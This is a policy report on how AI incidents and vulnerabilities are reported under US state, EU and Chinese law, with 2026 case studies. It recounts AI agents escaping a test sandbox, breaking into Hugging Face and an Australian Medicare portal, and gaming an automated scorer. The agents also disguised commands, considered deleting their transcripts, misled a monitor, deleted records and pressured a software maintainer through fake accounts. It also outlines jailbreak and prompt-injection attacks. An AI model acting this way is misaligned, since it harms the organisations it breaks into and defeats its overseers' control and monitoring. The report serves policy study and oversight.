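Whether the 24-hour rule applies depends on facts the company may not have. If the hacker worked alone and is in custody, there may be no imminent risk. But if messages on the computer show that an accomplice has a copy and plans to attack another factory, the company must warn someone by Tuesday morning.

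The EU deadline depends on the harm. If the hacker had permanently wrecked part of the power grid, the report would be due on 3 March. If the worker dies, it is due within ten days, by 11 March. Read literally, the rule counts those ten days from when the company learned of its model's involvement, so a death on 9 March would leave the company two days to report it. In practice, the company would probably add the death to the report it had already filed.

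The deadlines would change more if the company had become suspicious earlier. Suppose the police had shown it convincing evidence at 18:00 on Saturday 27 February. The 72-hour deadline in Illinois would then fall at 18:00 on Tuesday 2 March, only 33 hours after the company confirmed the match, and a cautious lawyer would assume the same deadline for New York. The EU report would be due on 4 March. In California, the company could still argue that its deadline was 16 March.

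If Moran's bill had been in force, the company would have had to report to Commerce by 8 March. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline would have been 09:00 on 4 March. A Chinese network operator that had a serious enough incident at the same hour would have had until 13:00 that day to report it.

### Who else learns of it

California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Illinois has almost the same rule. New York's office may send reports to any other "governmental entities", a term that is broader than the wording in the other two states and could include another state or a foreign regulator. It must also consider sending them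 to the state's attorney general.

None of these laws requires officials to pass on the reports they receive. In the example, four offices in three states and one in Brussels would each have a report of the same theft, but a federal agency would have none unless a state or the company chose to send it one. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national hub to receive reports of AI incidents and hazards, as the OECD defines them. The Federation acknowledges that the hub would overlap with existing public catalogues of software vulnerabilities.

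AI harms are hard to separate from cybersecurity incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on case studies of nine safety-critical industries, excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, but notes that the two can be related. That boundary is workable for research, but when a frontier developer's stolen model hurts someone, both kinds of incident have occurred, and an office that handles only one kind would miss part of what happened.

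Other developers often need the information most, because a method that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's. But none of the state laws provides for officials to send a report to a rival company, and the Code of Practice names only public authorities as recipients. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, but the exchange is voluntary.

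Earlier proposals were more ambitious. The British paper of October 2023 included other developers and the public among the recipients. It suggested that a report could state what happened, where and when, who was harmed, which models were involved and how the company could have avoided the incident. These contents are closer to the EU's later list than to California's four items.

Before any of the American state laws existed, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, with the most sensitive details going to the fewest people. A government biologist, for example, might see the full results of a dangerous test, while a competitor would learn only enough to check its own model. The state laws have adopted the report to government but left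 out most of the rest of the proposal.

Countries can share incident reports more easily if they record the same facts. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 mostly optional criteria covering matters such as the harm, its severity and the AI system involved. Each country still decides who must report and what to do with the answers. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission seeks to align its incident monitoring with the OECD framework wherever possible. The American states' forms would add little to a shared database, because the short plain statement they require may contain none of the details in that framework. A common format also does not give governments the legal power to send confidential reports abroad.

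### Secrecy, candour and the public

New York and Illinois, like California, exempt incident reports from their public records laws. New York's exemption still applies after the office forwards a report to another public body. California's exemption applies only to its own public records act, so a federal agency that received a copy would need a basis in federal law to withhold it. The EU's AI Act also requires officials to keep information from providers confidential.

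The public gets a summary instead. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce one each year from 1 January 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's summaries begin on 1 January 2028, and Illinois must produce its first by 1 January 2029. The theft in the example would first appear in an official summary about ten months after the company confirmed it. It would take up to 22 months in Illinois, where the worker was hurt.

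Some secrecy is justified because a detailed report may contain instructions for repeating an attack, and a company that expects its report to be published will have its lawyers write it. But the reporting sections of the three state laws do not stop an attorney general from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and in Illinois the attorney general receives the report directly. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal compares this with data-breach notices under EU privacy law, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. Moran's bill would keep reports from the public and ensure that companies do not waive legal rights by filing them, but Commerce could still use the reports for enforcement.

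Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation. NASA does not regulate aviation and cannot punish anyone. Its staff remove names and other identifying details and publish many of the reports so that other pilots can learn from them. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it promptly, which gives pilots a reason to report.

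The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. When an airliner crashes, a separate agency investigates and publishes its findings. Confidentiality in aviation therefore applies mainly to near misses, while disasters are public. The American state laws do nearly the reverse, requiring reports mostly after someone has been harmed, keeping those reports secret, and offering no protected channel for near misses.

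The aviation record therefore supports confidential reporting of near misses much more strongly than secrecy about deaths. A state could bar the use of a report's text in court while leaving the company liable for what it did. It could also publish an account of each grave incident once doing so no longer helped attackers. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report preceded SB 53, described their approach as "trust but verify", but an annual summary leaves the public little to verify.

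Anonymity is also hard to achieve with so few developers. There are thousands of pilots, so one can file a report without anyone guessing who it was. If California receives one report in a year, and newspapers have already covered a theft at one company, removing the company's name will hide very little. To keep the promise of anonymity, officials might have to publish only the number of reports.

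## How the incidents of 2026 reached governments

During 2026, AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were testing or training broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Governments mostly learned of these break-ins from the companies' public statements. Australia learned of one from an email to a tip-off inbox. If any developer filed a statutory incident report, it has not become public.

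These are the dates for the best-documented cases.

| Event | Date of event | Discovery by developer | Notice to victim | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | Not known | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, as the victim was a government agency | By 24 September |
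| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | Not known | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Not known | Not known | 9 September |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model it never intended to release. Both ran as agents, using software tools and working through tasks on their own. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet.

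The agents got out through flaws in a program that supplied them with software packages. They then used login credentials they found online to get into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package program. Staff rebuilt the program, told its maker about the flaw, and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these warnings could have led it to respond earlier,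 and says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The warnings were near misses, which the American state laws largely don't cover. If a law had required developers to report any breach of a test environment within 72 hours of an alert, the alert of 27 June would have made a report due on 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. With a 15-day deadline like California's, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the attack. An early report would have helped only if an official had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to stop the test.

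Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, announcing on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. It did not yet know whose model was responsible, as Willison notes in a chronology of the disclosures. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation that revealed OpenAI's connection to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

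That was quick, but Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and might have identified the company anyway. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the affected companies, but no government.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

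METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had instead said that they were trying to steal the answers to their test. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They had to rely on AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable, to do much of the reading. Their review did not cover the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it.

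METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff did. Nobody outside the company has published an explanation of why the test continued after 27 June. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether training had reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has already reported that its training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

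### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

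Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after discovering it. The public documents do not establish why OpenAI took so long to notify the agency after the discovery. In that interval, on 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face.

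The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later reviewed the episode. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first notice "inadequate" but described the company's later engagement as constructive.

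The review also criticised the government. Government procedures worked well for attacks by malicious hackers, but officials were unsure whether an AI agent acting without a human attacker was something new, so they did not consider the wider implications early enough. A legal duty to report would have solved only part of this problem, because the agency might have been just as slow to pass on the same email if OpenAI had sent it to the same inbox in August.

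### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model doing a hacking exercise had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

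One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. A second uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. A third broke into a company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic notified two of the three organisations on 27 July and was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. The account does not name the victims or mention any government being notified.

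The first search had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it said they were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September, and now thinks the models recklessly pursued their tasks and dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real. It also disclosed that the model that attacked the company with the matching name had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July.

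Early disclosures can contain errors. Anthropic says it published before completing a full analysis, and its first account was partly wrong. The risk of such errors is a good reason to require updates, as the EU's Code of Practice does. Under California's rules, an official could have received the July explanation but not the later correction.

Anthropic has given METR broader terms than OpenAI did. METR has at least eight weeks, can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and can speak to employees about confidential matters.

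Meta and Google confirmed similar events. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### The test at the UK AISI

One incident occurred during a government's own test. In July, the UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published its investigation in October and said no harm had resulted.

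The British government did not have to rely on a company's account of this incident, because the institute could replay the scenario. It found that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Government testing produced the evidence but also created the danger. No general reporting rule set a deadline for the institute to inform the public, and it published its full account about three months after the test.

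### What the laws would have required

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in 2026. Nobody is known to have been injured in any of these incidents or to have lost anything close to $1 billion, so three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do not apply, which leaves only deception. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the Hugging Face attack would have to meet every condition of that category to qualify.

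**Did the agents deceive OpenAI to defeat its controls or monitoring?** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR later found that the agents had researched ways to alter or delete their own transcripts, and had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That makes deception easier to prove, but OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, which is arguably neither a control nor a monitor.

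The test was probably not designed to elicit this behaviour. It measured hacking ability, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to leave the test environment or tamper with records.

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack caused limited financial loss and was far removed from mass casualties. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and both of these are on California's list. The dispute is about whether the attack made harm on the scale set by the statute materially more likely.

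Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR's evidence about disguised commands became public 16 days later.

The other cases are weaker. Nothing public suggests that the agent in the Medicare breach deceived OpenAI. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but when it ran a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. It is unsettled whether a model "uses deceptive techniques" if it misleads a monitor with a conclusion it may itself have accepted. The fake accounts in the UK AISI's case were the plainest deception, but they were aimed at an outsider, and the statute requires deception of the developer.

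In the EU, the main uncertainty is which models the duty covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and that the research model behind most of the attack was never put on the market. This argument does not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale and had run code on one of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI might reply that it had tested a different configuration from the one it sold.

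If Article 55 applies, a company that has signed the Code of Practice would probably have had to report the attack, because administrator-level access to another company's systems looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that has not signed would have to decide whether stolen code and credentials count as "serious harm to property". Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so OpenAI or Anthropic may have filed one without the public knowing.

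The next table assumes, for comparison, that each event was reportable and every law was in force. For the Medicare breach, it counts from 12 August, the latest possible date of discovery.

| Event | New York and Illinois, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days | California, 15 days | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August | Published on 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | 27 July | 29 July | 8 August | Published on 30 July |
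| Medicare portal | 15 August | 17 August | 27 August | Emailed the victim on 10 September |

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face came within every deadline, and Anthropic's July post came within California's. The Medicare notice would have missed all of them. Even a report made on time might not have helped Australia, because it would have gone to officials in the United States or Brussels, and the state laws do not require officials to warn a foreign victim.

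### The case for voluntary disclosure

The companies found most of what is now public through their own searches. Anthropic's first three incidents came to light within three days of OpenAI's announcement, without a regulator's order, and Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. Without OpenAI's retrospective review, the Medicare breach might never have become public.

Searches on this scale depend on the company's willingness to look. If each discovery leads to a fine or a lawsuit, a cautious company may search less. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that a voluntary system has a related problem, because companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. They would widen the duty to report but keep the burden light. Companies would send a short notice first and a full report once they had contained the incident, and trade secrets would stay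 confidential.

The two OpenAI cases show the weakness of letting the company decide when to notify victims. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but by then Hugging Face had already gone public and was looking for the attacker. OpenAI took at least 29 days to inform Services Australia, which was not known to be looking for anyone. The delay may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI was reviewing an enormous number of runs. But a deadline matters most when the victim does not know about the incident, because nobody else is pressing the company to disclose it.

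OpenAI now favours a stricter law in California. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered the existing law, SB 53. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants to go further and make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

### What governments changed

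American officials mostly used powers they already had. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and California sued the company in November. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and independent safety testing (The National, 2026). Representative Moran's reporting bill, introduced before the attack, would probably have required a report on Hugging Face by 27 July.

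Australia announced the broadest changes. On 10 November, the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that:

- breach mandatory safety and security obligations;
- refuse independent checks of their models;
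- fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents.

The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough qualified people to test models and investigate incidents.

The review also suggested a new criminal offence of failure to prevent harm. It would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

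The government plans to legislate in 2027 but has not yet set a time limit for "rapidly". The review recommended that ministers consider mandatory, time-bound reporting that includes "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct that departs from what the developer intended. That is much wider than California's definition and could cover the Medicare breach without proof of injury or deception.

A deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only part of the delay. Up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and OpenAI's email passed before the company had documented what its agent had done. To shorten that part of the delay, Australia would also have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run.

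## How vulnerabilities are reported and fixed

A vulnerability report describes a weakness that someone could exploit. A company that acts on it in time can prevent an incident, whereas an incident report is made after something has already gone wrong.

Frontier developers deal with two kinds of vulnerability. A model flaw is a weakness in an AI model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak, and usually only the developer can fix it. A software flaw is an error in ordinary code, for example in a web browser or a hospital's booking system. AI models now find many software flaws, and the software's makers, who may have nothing to do with AI, have to fix them.

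A flaw in an AI model's safeguards can help users find flaws in other software. Anthropic believed the June 2026 export order was a response to a jailbreak that let users search for software flaws with its models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. For ordinary software, the usual steps are:

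1. **Receipt.** The finder writes to an address that the maker has published. If the maker does not answer, or the flaw affects many makers, the finder can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. **Confirmation.** The maker's engineers repeat the attack on the same version of the product and check whether someone else has already reported it.
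3. **Severity rating.** They usually score the flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage it would do to the system.
4. **Fix.** Programmers correct the code and test that the correction breaks nothing else.
5. **Notice to others affected.** Companies whose products contain the same code receive the details early enough to prepare their own fixes.
6. **Publication.** The maker issues an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Security software uses these numbers to find machines that still need the fix.

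Many people who find vulnerabilities set a deadline for a fix when they report them. If no fix has appeared, Google's Project Zero team normally publishes the vulnerability after 90 days and CERT/CC after 45.

In October 2023, the UK government suggested that frontier developers build a similar process for models. It wanted the process to be easy to use and open to reports of almost any weakness, including:

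- jailbreaks and other unaddressed ways to misuse a model;
- prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds the model instructions to make it misbehave;
- extraction of private data, such as other users' conversations;
- tampering with training data;
- behaviour that departs substantially from what users want;
- bias, and poor performance in a particular setting, such as a healthcare chatbot that gives harmful advice.

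A software security team would not normally handle a complaint about bias. The government also suggested that developers publish their rules for deciding whom to tell about each kind of flaw, and set up ways to inform officials, police and other affected organisations. Telling these groups privately matters most when publishing details of a flaw would help attackers.

### Why model flaws are harder to handle

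Confirming a reported jailbreak is harder because a language model's output is partly random. The same prompt may defeat the safeguards on one attempt and fail on the next. If a jailbreak works on average once in 20 attempts, an engineer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work, and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer may also have changed the model since the researcher wrote the report.

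A company can also reject a report too quickly. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed a report about its Copilot agent as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. It later paid the finder $500.

The usual severity scores also fit AI vulnerabilities badly. They mainly measure damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a computer system. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon may do none of this damage, because the danger is in what the user does with the instructions.

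A vulnerability in a model may have no clean fix. A programmer can often trace a software flaw to a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can just delete the ones responsible for a jailbreak. The developer can retrain the model, which may change its behaviour elsewhere, or add a filter. A narrow filter misses paraphrases of the attack, while a broad one might block a nurse's question about overdoses.

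The same attack may also work on several companies' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed jailbreak text on openly available models and found that it also worked on commercial ones, though much less often on Anthropic's. A researcher with such a method has to decide which companies to tell, and each extra recipient could leak it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, cites Vultron, a software security protocol for disclosures that involve many parties.

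Developers have a good reason not to publish a jailbreak that has no fix, but they sometimes withhold flaws when that reason doesn't apply. The Next Web found that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub had all paid for reports of flaws in their AI agents without issuing a CVE number or a public advisory, though Anthropic updated the security notes in its documentation. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, every customer gets the repaired version at once. But customers who install an agent tool themselves may keep an old version for months, and without an advisory they may never learn that they need to replace it.

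### Bounties and legal protection

In a vulnerability disclosure programme, a company explains how outsiders can report flaws and what testing it permits. In a bug bounty, it also pays them for the flaws they report. Bounties suit software because the company can specify in advance what it will pay for. The UK government doubted that this approach would transfer directly to models, since it is hard to define beforehand what counts as a model flaw. A developer that paid for every jailbreak might receive many rewordings of the same one, but if it excluded jailbreaks, researchers would have less reason to report them privately.

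Some researchers who report vulnerabilities get no useful answer. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, notes that an earlier team received little response after reporting that a single invisible change to a text could disrupt several commercial language models.

Researchers also take a legal risk. Accessing a computer without authorisation is a crime in the United States. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith, but a company can still sue. Someone who only types prompts into a chatbot is less likely to face prosecution, but may break the terms of service and lose the account needed for the research. Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and does not mention researchers.

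The British paper recommended a safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. The promise binds only that company, so a prosecutor or another company whose systems the researcher enters could still take legal action.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more complete system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow common rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and offer researchers a safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

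The standard report would be the easiest part to adopt. If it recorded the model's version and the number of successful and failed attempts, engineers would know how many times to try to reproduce the problem before giving up. The shared infrastructure would save a researcher from contacting each developer separately, but someone would have to decide who is affected enough to be told. Thousands of companies may build on one model, and sending all of them a working jailbreak would be close to publishing it.

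### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 shows why a programme's rules matter. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's defences under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Cathedral's AI agents found a way into internal business systems in under 12 hours, according to Techreport's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026).

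The agents exploited flaws in software rather than in models. They got in through other companies' products, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration, and accessed salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models. Anthropic says they did not access source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

Much of what followed was ordinary coordinated disclosure. 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of Washington Post reporting, says Cathedral reported its findings through the programme and notified the software's makers. Anthropic closed the access paths, informed federal officials and switched off the affected products until their makers confirmed a fix. Cathedral went public on 26 October without naming the products.

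The two companies disagree about how Cathedral conducted the test. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not fully follow the bounty rules, did not disclose everything it did inside Anthropic's systems, and exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic also says that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

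Cathedral sells security tools and, according to an unnamed official, has contracts with three federal agencies, so an alarming result could help it win business. Anthropic has an interest in making the intrusion look small. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation. He concluded that the findings were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though many companies have the same problem.

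If Anthropic's charge about incomplete disclosure is right, it is the more serious one, because a company that does not know everything an intruder touched cannot be sure it has closed every way in. AI agents make a full record more important because they can open many files before a person checks what they are doing. The use of other companies' products also exposes a gap in safe harbours, since Anthropic can permit an attack on its own systems but cannot give permission on behalf of a software supplier.

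### More flaws than people can fix

Other security researchers can use AI to search for software flaws, and so can criminals. Finding a flaw has become much faster, but several later steps still depend on a person's time.

Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security firm Mandiant calculated in March 2026 that patches came an average of seven days after such attacks. At that average, even a customer who installed a patch the day it came out would have been exposed for a week.

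Another security firm, CrowdStrike, found that attackers used 88% of known flaws within two days, according to the newsletter The Deep View. The figure probably covers only flaws that attackers used at some point, because most flaws in public catalogues never lead to a known attack. Even so, an organisation that installs updates once a month has little time to protect itself. A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

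A small shortage of staff soon produces a long delay. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a week and 150 arrive. After ten weeks it has a backlog of 500. If it takes reports in order of arrival, a new one waits five weeks before anyone reads it, however serious the flaw it describes.

Fixing the flaws takes still more time. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software and struggle to keep up. A company may not know that its product contains a faulty component written by someone else, and an electricity or water utility may be unable to patch specialised industrial equipment at all. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, therefore called in August for "ruthless prioritization". CISA has told civilian federal agencies to fix flaws according to the risk they pose and how easily attackers can exploit them.

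### The US clearinghouse, Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". It requires the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that choose to take part. The clearinghouse has three main tasks:

- to coordinate scanning, so that participants do not duplicate or disrupt one another's searches for flaws;
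- to find software flaws and confirm that they are real;
- to decide which repairs come first and help distribute the patches.

A CyberScoop commentary noted that the 2 July deadline had passed without a launch and warned that the clearinghouse might function "like a committee". The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described it as already operating within the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, CISA and the Department of Homeland Security.

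Reports come in through VINCE, an online platform that CERT/CC already used for coordinated disclosure. Software removes duplicates and ranks the remaining reports, and CERT/CC's analysts decide which cases to take to the software's makers. Gold Eagle is also supposed to send confirmed findings to software makers, federal agencies and infrastructure operators more quickly. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) notes that it coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. It also does not replace companies' own disclosure programmes or the channels for reporting incidents. Because Gold Eagle covers software, a researcher with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models would have to report it elsewhere.

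Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch disagreed about which tasks were worth doing. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, saw value in checking and deduplicating reports before they reach software maintainers. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was somewhat outdated because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Moussouris doubted that the government could coordinate scanning, since researchers around the world will search wherever they like.

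Telling operators which patches to install first had more support. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting, which software makers usually don't. This guidance would help even if Gold Eagle received only a small share of all reports.

The main doubt is whether organisations have the capacity to handle the reports. Moussouris said that CERT/CC did not have enough funding for the analysts such a programme needs, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues more generally that most organisations lack basic processes for handling the reports they receive. If so, a faster intake system would only move the backlog to a later stage.

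Critics also questioned the choice of the Treasury. The department has some connection to the subject because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model, but researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC and CISA for years. Stamos said the government did not need to step in and should instead rebuild CISA, which had lost staff and partnerships under Trump. Industry had already started at least three coordination projects, called Lightwell, Akrites and Athena.

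Companies may also hesitate to share what they find. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that participation could be one of the clearinghouse's biggest challenges. The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats. On 3 September 2026, the law firm Wiley Rein warned in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that the law would expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it. Without it, participants might have to rely on protections in their contracts with the government.

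### Duties in the EU and China

The EU and China require software makers to report vulnerabilities. Their rules apply to software and connected devices in general, so they cover a frontier developer only where it sells such products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act would cover an AI coding tool that customers install, but probably not a model offered only over the internet.

Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that an attacker is actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. The reports go through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users. Most of the Act,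 including fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, does not apply until 11 December 2027.

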